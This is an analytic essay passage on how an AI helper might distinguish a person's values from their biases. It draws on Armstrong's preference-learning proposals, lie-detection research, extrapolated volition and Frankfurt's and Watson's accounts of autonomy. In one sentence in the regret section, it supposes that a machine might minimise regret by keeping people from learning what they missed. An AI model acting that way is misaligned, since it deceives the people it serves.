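This test is closer to the self-model definition than the wiring test, in which an onlooker decides that a random number has no bearing on need. In the chocolate example, the agent's own modeller determines what matters, so the reversed agent can have a genuine preference about the wheel.

Armstrong is right to say only that the human-like agent's liking for nuts is "likely" a preference. He assumes that variables the modeller leaves out don't matter, but not that everything it passes on does. If an agent has learned about its anchoring, its modeller might send the assessor the amount on the wheel with an instruction to discount it. Anchoring would still be a bias even though the amount is part of the message, and the helper would have to know what the message was for to see this.

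The criterion also suggests why people might disagree about the rude chocolate seller in *Three anchorings*. One customer thinks "he was rude to me" and then asks herself what she is willing to pay. Another believes she is judging only the chocolate but still offers less. If these thoughts reflect what their modellers pass on, the seller's rudeness probably triggers a preference in the first customer and a bias in the second, so a single verdict for everyone would be wrong about one of them.

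Armstrong avoids the labelling problem in this example by stipulating that terms such as "modeller" mean what they appear to mean. The diagram helps somewhat, because only the modeller can question the other part and give the final answer. But a company's press officer also chooses what to ask the engineers and reads out their replies, and we wouldn't infer what the company wants from the questions the press officer forgot to ask. The helper needs a further reason to believe that the part in the modeller's position represents what the agent wants.

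### Regret

Without access to the agent's code or brain, a helper has to rely on what the agent says and does. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong distinguishes between regretting an outcome and regretting one's own action. If a man misses his sister's wedding because his train was cancelled, and regrets it, he presumably wanted to be there, so his regret is evidence about his reward function. If someone says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", their regret is evidence about their planner. Armstrong thinks this second kind of regret helps people see themselves as partly irrational.

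A helper trying to identify biases needs to distinguish regret about an outcome from regret about what influenced the decision. Someone who regrets buying a keyboard because it broke gives the helper no evidence about anchoring, whereas someone who regrets letting an irrelevant number raise their offer is rejecting that number's influence.

Regret is informative only if people feel it selectively because, as one reader pointed out, a person who regretted every choice would reveal nothing about their preferences. Armstrong warns that a machine guided by regret alone might simply minimise regret, for example by keeping people from learning what they had missed. To find out which regrets are genuine, he considers both looking for their correlates in the brain and body and asking people.

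### Asking people

Asking people is an obvious method, and Armstrong wonders why anyone would restrict it to regret. But people lie, mislead and have biases about themselves. A designer might try to correct for this by training a machine on statements labelled as honest or dishonest. Armstrong objects that the labels are also human statements. If a person says "I am not racist" and then labels that statement true, the label is no more reliable than the original claim. If other people supply the labels, the machine learns what one group thinks of another group's honesty. He thinks the result would have some use, but he expects it to fail hideously in some unusual cases.

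He looks for the standards that people use when they call one another irrational, rather than trusting all answers equally. Some of these standards come from logic, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But people don't usually call someone irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. A change of preference looks irrational only when nothing important about the situation has changed, so these judgements depend largely on a theory of which differences between situations don't matter.

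A commenter made a similar point about money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, growing steadily poorer. An observer needs to know what sorts of things the agent cares about before calling this behaviour irrational, though people often treat a money pump as decisive proof of irrationality. An agent that greatly enjoyed being anchored might pay for the experience as people pay for a concert.

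Armstrong tries to bring out people's theory of what matters with three versions of the anchoring experiment:

- In a quiet classroom, the participants hear a random number before they name a price.
- The seller insults the participants or compliments them.
- The seller insults or compliments the participants, who know that the whole exchange and their decisions will be broadcast to the world.

He ran no experiment, but he would bet that people pay more after a compliment than after an insult. He considers the influence of the random number a bias, the response to public treatment perfectly rational, and the response to private treatment somewhere in between.

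He explains these verdicts by the stories people tell about themselves. These stories contain a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, in place of many simple preferences. People treat a small, isolated preference as a quirk or a compulsion, and feel that they could lose it without changing who they are. An insult can be part of someone's story, and matters more when the whole world is watching, but the random number has no place in anyone's story. The normative assumption is that an influence is more likely to be a value if it engages the emotions and stories by which people understand themselves.

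This assumption needs an exception for ordinary tastes. Few people would mention liking nuts in chocolate in an account of who they are, but nearly everyone would call it a preference. Armstrong makes an exception for preferences about the thing on sale, which covers the nuts, but he does not explain why a minor liking for a flavour should count as a preference when a minor liking for matching numbers doesn't.

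He suggests training a machine to recognise the main human emotions and narratives before letting it question people and interpret their answers. He acknowledges that the machine would still be learning from human answers, but expects this to be more stable than letting it invent its own categories. He also concedes that people's narratives are vague and inconsistent, that cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently, and that somebody could change the verdict by invoking another narrative. He gives honour as an example of a category that has lost popularity; a machine that consulted a duellist's story about himself would have found that an insult mattered a great deal.

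### Signs of lying

*Using lying to detect human values* starts from the observation that people sometimes grimace or hesitate when they claim values they plainly lack. This is puzzling if no observation can establish what a person values, because nobody could then catch them lying. Armstrong's answer is that people have a self-model of their values, which makes those values feel like facts to them, so lying about values triggers the same responses as lying about facts. He proposes training a machine to detect lies about factual matters and then giving it a large collection of statements about morals, values and preferences. The proposal's normative assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

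One advantage of the method over the labelled database is that researchers can sometimes check a factual statement without relying on anyone's word. For example, if they show a participant a film and ask what was in it, they know which answers are false.

The reader who replied to Armstrong about self-declared animal lovers thought that most people who claim values they obviously lack are sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would pass them. For Armstrong's purposes, that is the correct result if they plan with the belief. The reply is therefore mainly an objection to the definition, and its strength depends on how well people know their own drives. Another reader noted that "I value animals" gives almost no information, while "I value animals more than economic growth" would be useful. A helper has to make trade-offs, and it can't learn how from a sincere answer to a vague question.

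Research on lie detection also makes the method look weaker than Armstrong's argument suggests. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pools the results of 3,653 computer models that classify written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. It estimates their average accuracy at 74.4% when half the statements are lies, where guessing would score 50%. Methods in which people code the content of statements by hand reach about 70%, and unaided human judges, including professionals, often do no better than chance. These results cast some doubt on Armstrong's starting observation, since people notice the bad liars and miss the good ones.

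Accuracy of about 74% might still be useful for filtering a large collection of statements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies and the detector is equally accurate on lies and truths. It would flag about 74 of the lies and about 230 of the 900 honest statements. If the helper threw out everything flagged, the share of lies would fall from 10% to just under 4%, but a quarter of the honest statements would be lost. The loss would matter more if the detector tended to misjudge the same kinds of people, because the helper would hear less from them.

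The filter would probably do worse on real claims about values, which often mix truth with exaggeration. Someone who overstates their concern for animals may well love their own dog. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested models on lies embedded in otherwise true statements, and the best model reached 64%.

Armstrong's method also requires a detector trained on one subject to work on another. Loconte and colleagues found that testing a model on a different dataset lowered its accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on average. They also cite studies in which models that could detect deceptive opinions did no better than chance on deceptive intentions.

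*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) provides evidence closer to Armstrong's assumption. The researchers asked people in Germany and Britain to write arguments for factual claims that they did or did not believe, for example about whether camels store water or fat in their humps. None of the linguistic cues examined had a statistically significant correlation with lying, and the classifiers performed close to chance. The classifiers did much better on an existing collection of essays for and against the writers' own views on moral issues such as euthanasia. Apart from large language models that the researchers had only prompted, the classifiers had F1 scores between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. F1 penalises both missed lies and false alarms.

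Armstrong needs the cues to lying to be the same for opinions and facts, so the finding that lies about moral opinions were easier to detect does not by itself support him. At least one cue differed. A standard word-counting program scores how authentic each text sounds. Higher scores went with honesty in two collections of opinion essays, but with lying in a collection of short factual statements and in another of people's descriptions of their plans for the coming week. A detector that had learned this cue from the factual statements would apply it backwards to the opinions. The correlations were weak, however, and Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the good results on moral essays are due more to how the essays were collected than to any general sign of deception.

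These studies do not rule out Armstrong's method. They analyse only words, whereas his examples are facial expressions and hesitation, and the participants in the experiments with camels and moral essays had little to lose if their lies failed. Loconte and colleagues stopped searching for studies in March 2025, so their estimate leaves out newer language models. Better detectors may well exist or be on the way, but it would be hard to confirm that they work on values. In the experiments on moral opinions, the researchers knew what the participants really thought only because the participants had told them.

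## Correcting a self-model that contradicts itself or changes

A reader of Armstrong's post on self-modelling, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, asked him to imagine a philosopher who uses heroin. The philosopher keeps changing his mind about whether the drug satisfies his real preferences, though the experience of taking it stays the same. Introspection might change his view one month, a philosophical argument the next, and his own brain scans the month after. He can't state his biases with confidence because he never knows whether he will change his mind about them again. If his reward is whatever he models himself as wanting, his craving for heroin is a value in some months and a bias in others.

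The reader suggested that such a person might want a helper to use the view he would reach after long thought, but added that he might never settle on one. Armstrong agreed that changes of opinion were a major issue. His answer, published a month later, starts with the opinions a person already holds, including contradictory ones, and tries to combine them.

### Weights and endorsements

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes how a machine might turn one person's inconsistent values into a single reward function. Armstrong wants the result to be adequate, even if it is ugly. He thinks elegant theories, such as the theory that only pleasure matters, tend to ignore vast parts of what people care about. An adequate reward function must not lead to outcomes disastrous by the person's current values. Any strong value or meta-preference must also strongly influence the function,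 unless it conflicts strongly with the person's other values.

The building blocks are statements the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon". For each statement, the machine estimates a weight between 0 and 100 for how strongly the person holds it. The machine also estimates the statement's endorsements, which are numbers between −1 and 1 for how strongly the statement supports or opposes a particular reward function or another statement.

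Armstrong's example is somebody who likes bacon and wants to be slim. The reward function Rb is 1 if the person always indulges and 0 if they never do, and the slimness reward Rs is the reverse. Suppose that "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 40 and fully endorses Rb, while "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 60 and fully endorses Rs. The machine multiplies each weight by the endorsement and adds the results:

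40 Rb + 60 Rs

Always indulging scores 40 and never indulging scores 60. A compromise may score higher than either. If eating bacon only at weekends gave half of the bacon reward and nine-tenths of the slimness reward, it would score 20 + 54 = 74.

Now add a third statement, "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 20. Someone who says this doesn't want to be fat. Armstrong distinguishes "I want to be thin", which endorses Rs, from "I want to be fat", which endorses its negative, −Rs. "I don't want to care about my weight" gives a negative endorsement to both. It can therefore shrink a reward but never reverse it, and the formula needs a floor at zero:

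coefficient of R = max(0, sum of weight × endorsement of R over all statements)

The third statement has an endorsement of −1, so it lowers the slimness coefficient from 60 to 40. If its weight were 80, the coefficient would be 0 rather than −20, so a helper would stop caring whether the person is slim but would not try to make them fatter.

Under this scheme, a drive can be partly a value and partly a bias. If the person rejects a drive strongly enough, its coefficient is zero and the helper ignores it. If the person only half rejects it, the helper gives it less weight. This seems to describe how people regard bacon better than labeling the desire for it simply a value or a bias. It is less obviously right for anchoring, since hardly anyone wants a shopping assistant to cater to that even slightly.

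### Statements about other statements

People can also disapprove of their own preferences. One of Armstrong's examples is "Short-term values are less important", which negatively endorses the statement about liking bacon. Such meta-preferences may form circles, as when someone disapproves of their laziness out of ambition and of their ambition out of laziness.

Armstrong avoids this by putting the statements in some order and adjusting their weights one at a time. Each statement starts with its own weight, which rises or falls according to each earlier statement's endorsement of it, multiplied by that earlier statement's adjusted weight. No weight can fall below zero. The machine repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

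Suppose a statement with a weight of 30 disowns the liking for bacon, which has a weight of 40. The liking falls to 40 − 30 = 10 if the disowning statement comes first, and stays at 40 if the liking comes first. Averaging over the two orders gives 25, so the reward function becomes 25 Rb + 60 Rs, leaving aside the statement about not being worried.

The method always produces an answer, even when statements disown each other in a circle. If two statements each weigh 50 and fully disown each other, each ends up with 25, because the one that comes first cancels the other and the method averages over both orders. But this averaging also protects drives that a person rejects. In half of all orders, the drive comes before the statement that disowns it and keeps its full weight, so a single disowning statement can never remove more than half of that weight. If the philosopher's craving for heroin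 weighed 80 and his rejection of it weighed 100, the craving would still count for 40.

The result also depends on how the machine records the disapproval. If it records that the person disowns the reward function Rb directly, as they disown Rs by saying they're not worried, it removes the full 30 and leaves 10. If it records that they disown the statement "I like eating bacon", it leaves 25. Someone who says "I wish I didn't care so much about bacon" could mean either, and probably hasn't considered the difference.

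Another reader proposed sorting the statements into levels, so that each level endorses or disowns only the level directly below it. The machine would keep adding levels and use the value that the weights converge to. The reader admitted that the weights might not converge, and might instead alternate forever between one answer on odd levels and another on even levels. In his later work, Armstrong also let each meta-preference refer only to those below it. In the bacon example, the liking would then fall to 10, and a strong enough meta-preference could remove a drive entirely.

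The last stage of the 2018 scheme lets a person's meta-preferences change the method of combination. Armstrong noticed that some people would object on principle to a machine telling them what they want, and would declare that their reward was something else. He wasn't sure how to resolve this or whether he needed to. If a person would object equally to every answer, the machine may as well ignore the objection. But if they would object less to some answers, it can count that in those answers' favour.

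### Opinions that change or have yet to form

A person's present opinions can't settle a question they have never considered. In Armstrong's simplified example, liposuction would let somebody eat bacon and stay slim without any drawbacks. The person has no view on it, so the statement "I want to avoid liposuction" has a weight of zero. They will oppose it if they first hear of it as a way for lazy people to cheat, but favour it if they first hear of it as a way for efficient people to optimise.

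Armstrong therefore replaces each present weight with a forecast. The machine considers possible futures in which the person has formed an opinion on the matter without undue influence from the machine. In each future, it averages the statement's weight over time, discounting later opinions. With his suggested discount of one part in a thousand per day, an opinion held a thousand days from now counts about 37% as much as one held today. The machine then averages the results across the futures according to their probability.

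The forecast also helps the machine correct for people's mistakes. People often want to be slim because they expect it to make them healthier or happier. If the forecast shows that someone would get slim, be no happier and lose interest in being slim, the machine gives slimness a low weight and happiness a high one.

The forecast works less well for the heroin-using philosopher. If his approval of the drug swings between 0 and 80, spending about as long at each, the machine will settle on roughly 40, a value he never agrees with. Armstrong raises a similar case, in which a weight will turn out to be either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The machine sets it at 5, but the person's own view ends up at 0 or 10. They might reasonably want to agree with the reward function the machine is pursuing for them, which would give the machine a reason to steer them towards 5.

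A machine that relies on forecasts of a person's later views can also mistake giving up for learning. Armstrong describes a dieter who now sees himself as disciplined and able to overcome his weaknesses. The machine predicts that he'll find slimming unpleasant, abandon it, and come to see himself as someone who accepts his foibles, so it gives slimness a low weight now. The dieter may be growing wiser, but a heroin user who is about to relapse and then talk himself into approving of it follows the same course, and few people would say his later opinion reveals what he wanted all along. Armstrong excludes histories the machine has rigged, but does not say whether a history shaped by a craving also counts as rigged. He calls the exact definition of the permitted histories vitally important and leaves it for later work.

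### Partial preferences

In June 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that returned to the person's preferences at or around a single moment. It aims to build a utility function, which here does the same job as a reward function, out of what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations in a person's mental model that differ in one respect. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who is going to the cinema and would rather take a friend. The person's mental model contains the film, themselves, and the friend's presence or absence. The rest of the universe could be quite different without affecting the preference.

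The agenda keeps the main idea of the self-model definition, that what people really prefer at a given moment is whatever they model as the better option. Listeners tend to argue about how Armstrong combines these preferences, but he considers finding them more important, because that step determines what counts as a preference.

A person has only a few such models in mind at any moment, so the machine has to find out what they would think if asked. The agenda does this with brief hypotheticals, such as whether a man would have wanted sushi if he had walked past a certain restaurant. The hypotheticals have to be brief because a long description can create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Armstrong also requires the situations to be "reasonable" and discards whatever a person would endorse outside them, since drugs or brain surgery could make somebody endorse almost anything.

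The requirement to ask the person at reasonable times already partly separates values from biases, before the person's own classification is used. The philosopher may approve of heroin just after a dose, despise it the next morning and crave it by the evening, so whoever decides which of these times are reasonable largely decides whether his desire for heroin is classed as a value or a bias.

A complicated question can bring out many partial preferences. Armstrong considers whether, during the fire at Notre-Dame, ten firefighters should save a relic said to come from the True Cross if there were a 10% risk that all ten would die. He weighs the relic's age, the pleasure it would give millions of people, and the years of life the firefighters could lose. He also warns himself against status quo bias, the tendency to favour things as they are. He treats this warning as a meta-preference and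 the reasons about history and lives as ordinary preferences. The machine can therefore learn from one train of thought both what he cares about and which of his drives he distrusts.

Fears show the same distinction. Most people fear touching a fire and don't want to lose that fear, but someone afraid of flying may wish they weren't. Fear on a fairground ride is harder to classify, because riders don't want it to cripple them but would be disappointed to feel nothing. A person who says "I would like to be free of bias" must have some idea of what a bias is. The agenda suggests that the machine use this idea to sort the person's other preferences.

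The agenda also corrects for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine keeps his preferences for happiness and respect but steers him away from the relationship.

The machine adds up preferences about the world, but it combines preferences about what sort of person one is using a smoothed version of the minimum, because Armstrong thinks these "identity preferences" are more fragile. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. Suppose someone wants to be both honest and generous. A life that scores 10 for honesty and 0 for generosity has the same sum as one that scores 5 for each, but its minimum is 0 rather than 5. Using the minimum keeps the machine from sacrificing one part of a person's identity to another.

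### A robot with an untidy self-model

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the agenda to a robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") from a conveyor belt into bins. Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left the robot with many small, overlapping preferences. For example, it would rather see a red cube in the cube bin than in the egg bin or on the floor, and rather on the floor than on the belt. Its answers vary with the wording of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a spread.

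The robot dislikes seeing any object move along the belt towards the exit, but it has no preference between a blue egg on the belt and one on the floor. Since nothing links the belt situations to the floor situations, the first attempt at combining these preferences gives both groups the same average value. It therefore ranks an egg near the start of the belt above an egg on the floor, which nothing in the robot's preferences supports.

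The robot's own meta-preferences help tidy this up. One, that only preferences involving the bins should matter, outweighs the preferences about the belt and eliminates them. Another, that eggs and cubes should be treated symmetrically, is too weak to make the weights fully equal. The result is close to what a human engineer would have written, but Armstrong designed both the untidy preferences and the meta-preferences that improve them. The example therefore shows that the method can run, but gives no evidence that people's meta-preferences usually make things better.

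Armstrong then adds a second robot to the room. Before work starts, the first robot expects to care equally about its own sorting and its colleague's. Halfway through, it turns out to care more about its own until it has caught up. This changes its self-model, so the machine must choose between the earlier and the later view. Suppose the robot has a strong meta-preference for being judged by its future views, but wrongly expects these to be impartial. The machine can forecast those views more accurately and use them instead, which corrects the robot's self-model by the robot's own standard. If the robot had no such meta-preference, the machine would need a default rule, and Armstrong leaves open which view that rule should favour.

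One commenter questioned where the weights come from. People may be unable to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not know it. If the weights come only from people's answers, the utility function will contain this error. The commenter wanted the machine to learn about such errors from other kinds of evidence, so that it doesn't rely on the self-model alone.

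Purple cubes and purple eggs then arrive on the belt, and the robot's preferences don't cover them. It could ignore them, treat them as imperfect versions of the objects it knows, or use the two spare bins for objects in between. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong calls such gaps the hardest problem in the agenda. He gives the example of a dubious politician who wins an election and starts to act like a tyrant. Citizens may have firm views about resisting tyranny and respecting elections, but none about a case that involves both.

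By 2022 he was working on the general problem under the name "concept extrapolation". In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), another podcast interview, he describes what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. He compares this to the ether, the medium that physicists once supposed carried light. When they abandoned it, they extended the old results into a new framework rather than throwing out all the physics based on it. Concepts such as "addiction" could break down in a similar way. If a new drug gave the philosopher the same high without withdrawal or harm to his health, a helper could not infer what he wants done about it from his settled view that heroin is an addiction.

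### What the agent would conclude on reflection

The reader who introduced the philosopher preferred to let him finish thinking, or to have the helper work out where his thinking would lead. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. A machine would do what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner quotes this definition in *New year, new research agenda post* to explain why he doesn't want an AI that merely conforms to the average of people's present judgements. The definition also requires the extrapolation to converge and people's wishes to cohere. For a single person, the corresponding rule would be that a drive is a bias if the person would reject it after enough reflection of the right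 kind.

Philosophers had developed similar accounts of what is good for a person. In 1986 Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill longs for milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. His informed counterpart would want him to want clear liquids instead. The counterpart needn't want the same thing for himself. Someone who had never been dependent on heroin might recommend a gradual reduction in dose to his dependent self, even though he had no use for one. In 1989 David Lewis equated valuing something with desiring to desire it. He said that something is a value if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it as fully as possible. On his account, a thoughtful addict may desire the high without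 valuing it.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that no adviser could have all the information. To compare two lives, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside, but some lives feel as they do partly because the person living them doesn't know the alternatives. An Amish farmer who had also experienced every other way of life would not experience his own as an ordinary Amish farmer does. If the adviser forgets each life before he tries the next, it is unclear how he could compare them afterwards. The philosopher's case has a smaller version of this problem. An adviser who has never craved heroin lacks some of the relevant experience, but one who does crave it may no longer judge clearly.

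Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information might change the adviser's character, and that the actual person could then ask why the wishes of someone so different should govern their life. Her objection is a bigger problem than Sobel's for extending Armstrong's self-model definition by idealisation, because that definition relies on the agent's own view of itself. The more the helper improves that view, the less clearly it remains the agent's own.

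Armstrong also worries about reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted their preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree. He told the Future of Life Institute that very simple preferences, or complete indifference, reach this state easily. A process that rewards agreement among preferences may therefore reach it by discarding some of them. If people with very different values all end up with similar ones, he takes this as a sign that the process has discarded most of their original values. A defender of extrapolation could reply that people would also converge if reflection removed their errors. We can't tell from convergence alone which has happened, so the defender would need an independent way to recognise an error.

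The two approaches overlap when a person wants the helper to use their considered opinion. Armstrong counts this wish as a meta-preference and gives it weight, and he expects philosophers to end up with more idealised utility functions than most people. But he limits that weight, because a wish to adopt any view supported by a long and convincing argument would get round the rule that hypotheticals must be brief, and because many incompatible theories can sound convincing. The philosopher who wants to be judged by the views he would reach at the end of his deliberations would therefore get only part of his wish.

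June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI gives a more technical version of idealisation. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the machine searches for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure and gives the shortest description of its behaviour. The algorithm may include higher-order norms, the standards by which a person decides what to value or how to decide. Ku uses these norms to correct the person's ordinary values, so the standard comes from the person's brain rather than from an outside idea of rationality. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the machine then searches for something like a centre of gravity among the corrected utility functions of different people.

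Ku specifies what the machine should look for in more detail than Yudkowsky does, but her proposal assumes the machine already has the model of the brain that is hardest to obtain. In a discussion under *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter doubted that a machine could discover someone's values first and fit them into its model of the world later. He thought a brain's parts count as beliefs or values only within a particular way of describing the person, so the machine would have to work out both together. Ku replied that she aimed to specify the right target, and that a practical system could use approximations to reach it. That division of labour is fair, but the commenter's objection applies to the target itself, because if several descriptions of the brain fit equally well, they may contain different higher-order norms.

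### Bad meta-preferences

Both approaches trust a person's meta-preferences to improve their values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on philosophical problems in AI alignment, questioned this in a discussion with Armstrong in 2019. He said he would worry less if the method used the meta-preferences of a moral philosopher such as William MacAskill. But he thought many people have terrible meta-preferences, and others have meta-preferences that lead them in incompatible directions. If moral realism is true, meaning some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, these people can't all be right, and a method that gives each of them what they endorse could end terribly.

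Dai put the objection in terms of moral truth, but it also applies to the distinction between values and biases. A father who grew up believing that tenderness is weakness might often be tender with his son and afterwards feel ashamed of it. In his self-model, the tenderness is a bias, so a helper that follows the model would help him become colder.

Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the person's preferences than to their meta-preferences, and that he was working on how to avoid meta-preferences that are both ignorant and confident. Giving preferences more weight would protect the father's tenderness, but it would also protect a heroin user's craving from his wish to be rid of it, since in both cases a strong drive conflicts with a disapproving judgement. To treat the two men differently, the helper needs a reason to trust one judgement over the other, and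 their self-models can't supply it because each man endorses his own. Excluding ignorance is more promising, since the father's judgement may rest on a false belief about what tenderness does to children. But if he knows the facts and still disapproves, the helper has the same problem. Armstrong accepts this consequence in his agenda, where he writes that the method should filter out a person's factual errors but will preserve their bigotry or selfishness.

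Sometimes a meta-preference protects an error. In *preferences over non rewards*, Armstrong imagines a religious believer whose faith is mistaken and who wants to go on believing. The believer avoids certain sceptical arguments, but is sure that his deity would protect him from doubt if he looked into them. Correcting the belief would override his strong preference about what he should believe, but respecting that preference would leave in place the false belief it depends on. Armstrong's rule for the mistaken dater would favour correction, but the dater never asked to be left in ignorance.

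Armstrong also doubted that moral realism was coherent enough to plan around, though he said he would defer to a particular theory if given compelling reasons for it. Dai wanted more protection and called for "metaphilosophical paternalism", meaning that a machine should not simply accept each person's way of settling philosophical questions. He had a small hope that researchers would find a way of doing philosophy that most philosophically sophisticated people recognise as right, much as people came to agree on how to do mathematics and science. He feared that, until then, schemes like Armstrong's would lock in people's mistakes.

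In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner distrusts meta-preferences for reasons that don't depend on moral realism. He observes that people often give advice about reasoning that would be disastrous for a machine to follow, so he trusts the result less with each added layer of such advice. He traces part of the problem to the brief hypotheticals, because each is answered with no memory of the others and the machine has no explicit model of the whole person to keep the answers consistent. He also suspects that most of the difficulty lies in the first step, because the machine must already be good at understanding people to extract a preference along with the mental model behind it.

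A commenter thought ordinary machine learning might be enough. The system could find every reasonable generalisation of what a person has said, construct cases where these generalisations conflict, and ask the person about them until few remained. Steiner answered that people give unprincipled and contradictory answers about unfamiliar situations, and sometimes say foolish things to protect their self-image. More questions would help a machine predict what the person will say, but he did not think this was the same as learning what they want.

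Steiner still gives meta-preferences a role in his own proposal. In *New year, new research agenda post*, he imagines a smoker whose behavior an observer can predict well by assuming he wants cigarettes. But the smoker wants anyone who models him to treat his smoking as an addiction. Steiner's machine would generate a huge variety of predictive models of the world, each attributing some values to the smoker, and score them by rules its designers had chosen. It would then look in the highest-scoring models for the smoker's preferences about how to model him, adjust the scoring rules slightly to respect those preferences, and repeat the process.

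If the rules change only a little at a time, no single remark about reasoning can overturn everything else, which partly answers Steiner's own complaint about the agenda. But the smoker's wish can affect the rules only if models that contain it score highly in the first round. A machine that starts by scoring models on how well they predict his purchases may favor one in which he likes cigarettes and has nothing to correct. One of the problems Steiner lists as unsolved is how to choose which apparent preferences to treat as biases at the outset.

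## Whether endorsement makes a drive the agent's own

Steiner's smoker wants his smoking treated as an addiction, and Armstrong's self-model definition would classify it as one because of that wish. It isn't obvious why the wish should decide this, since the wish and the craving are both in the smoker's head. Philosophers know this as a problem about autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, every account of autonomy tries to explain which influences undermine a person's authority over their own actions and which are merely part of how the person governs themselves.

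### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as smoke, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have a first-order desire. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving, to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. Other people want a particular desire to be the one that makes them act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks nobody counts as a person without such volitions.

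Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. By taking sides, he makes the desire to refrain more truly his own, so he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug isn't his. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict but doesn't care which wins, though he can still reason cleverly about where to get the drug.

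A helper that relied on second-order volitions would treat the unwilling addict's craving as a bias and the willing addict's as a value. It couldn't classify a wanton's desires, because a wanton has no second-order volitions. Frankfurt counts all very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, yet a hungry baby surely wants milk. So endorsement can't be the only thing that makes a drive a value, though it might still determine which drives are values for adults who have views about their desires.

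Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends his position that the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug and the unwilling addict is not. Neither man controls what he does, but they differ in whether their actions express who they are. A helper needs the same distinction, even though it doesn't have to blame anyone.

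Frankfurt also leaves more room for error than Armstrong does. He allows that desires may be unconscious, that people may be wrong about which desires they have, and that they can deceive themselves about second-order desires as easily as first-order ones. For him, the unwilling addict's beliefs about himself are evidence of what he wants, whereas under the self-model definition those beliefs determine what he wants.

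### Stopping the regress

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. He wrote that adding one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The unwilling addict craves the drug, wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. If he doesn't care whether that third desire is satisfied, he is a wanton one level up. If he does care, he has a further desire, and the same question arises about it.

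Frankfurt anticipated this objection and answered that a person can commit himself decisively to a desire, and that the commitment then "resounds" through all the higher levels. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work has no further question about whether he wants to want it. Watson found this either arbitrary or an admission that commitment, rather than the level of a desire, makes the desire a person's own. He added that people usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. They first ask what is most worth doing, and only then, for the same reasons, want the corresponding desire to move them to act.

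The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports that Frankfurt later relied instead on a person's satisfaction with their motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. This stops the regress, because not resisting a desire isn't a further desire. But people can also fail to resist because they are worn out or have never imagined living differently.

Watson's own account divides the mind by the sources of motivation. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with factual beliefs, produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system consists of whatever moves the person to act. The two largely overlap, since someone who never felt inclined to act on a supposed value would not hold it. But a person can also be moved to do something they don't value. Watson's examples include a mother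 who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player losing badly who wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any value in the act.

He also compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, though he considers giving up sex a real loss. The other thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work and sees no loss in giving them up. On Watson's account, the first man has a value that other values outweigh, and the second has a desire that doesn't reflect his values. A helper could offer the first man some compensation for what he gives up, but the second would have no loss to compensate. Watson does think appetites can contribute to what people value. Most people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced both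 hunger and food.

Watson thinks the valuational system has authority because a person can reject some of their ends only from the standpoint of others that they keep, so nobody can step outside the whole system. This is a better reason to stop there than a bare commitment, but the helper still has to identify the system. Watson says that a person's values are the principles and ends they would describe, in a cool moment free of self-deception, as those of a good and defensible life. He concedes that a strong desire can temporarily distort a person's judgement of what is good, so a helper would have to know which moments are cool before it could know what the person values.

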